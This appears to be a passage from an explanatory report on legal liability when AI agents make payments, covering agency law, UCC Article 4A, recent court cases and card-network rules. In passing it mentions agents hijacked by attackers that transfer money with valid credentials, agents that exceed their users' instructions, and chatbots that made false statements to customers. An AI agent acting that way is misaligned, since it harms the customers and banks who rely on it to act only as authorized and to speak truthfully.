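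Apparent authority depends on what the company led the outsider to believe, not on what it told the agent. A company that introduces its purchasing agent to suppliers as the contact for all orders strengthens a supplier's claim that the agent acted with its authority. The company could weaken such claims by telling suppliers in advance that the agent can't change delivery addresses or bank details. A supplier deceived by someone impersonating the agent has a much weaker claim, because the company did nothing to suggest that the impostor worked for it.

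The company might try to recover its loss from the agent's provider. Goodwin says existing law does not settle such disputes, so the result would depend on what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records exist. A signed record of the exact transaction could be useful evidence.

### What courts and regulators have decided

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have applied Article 4A to a payment order from an AI agent in a published decision. Courts have begun to apply ideas from agency law to AI in other settings. PYMNTS reports that a court allowed discrimination claims against the software company Workday to proceed on the theory that its AI screening tool acted as an employer's agent. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts and regulators holding businesses responsible for false statements by their chatbots. Those businesses had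 deployed the chatbots to customers, and the cases don't settle who pays when an attacker has hijacked an agent.

The most prominent appeal, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerned access to a website. Alex Goryachev reports that the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary injunction on August 4, 2026, and sent the case back to the lower court. Harvard's JOLT Digest explains that the judges treated the user, not the agent's provider, as the one who had accessed Amazon, partly because the agent ran on the user's own computer. A court might reason differently about an agent that runs on a vendor's servers.

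Commentators disagree about whether the division of losses between customers and banks is settled. Goodwin considers it largely settled that a customer who gives credentials to an agent is responsible for what follows, unless the bank broke its own security procedures or had notice that the customer had withdrawn the credentials. Digital Transactions, a trade publication, describes a consumer's hijacked agent making a large transfer with valid credentials and says no established framework divides the loss among the customer, the agent and the bank. For business customers, the text of Article 4A supports Goodwin's view, though no court appears to have applied it to a case involving a hijacked agent.

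Card networks have started to write their own rules. Visa requires companies that provide payment agents to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. Banks may still not see the user's instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panelists at a banking conference in November discussed how a bank that can see what an agent spent could also verify what the customer had authorized.
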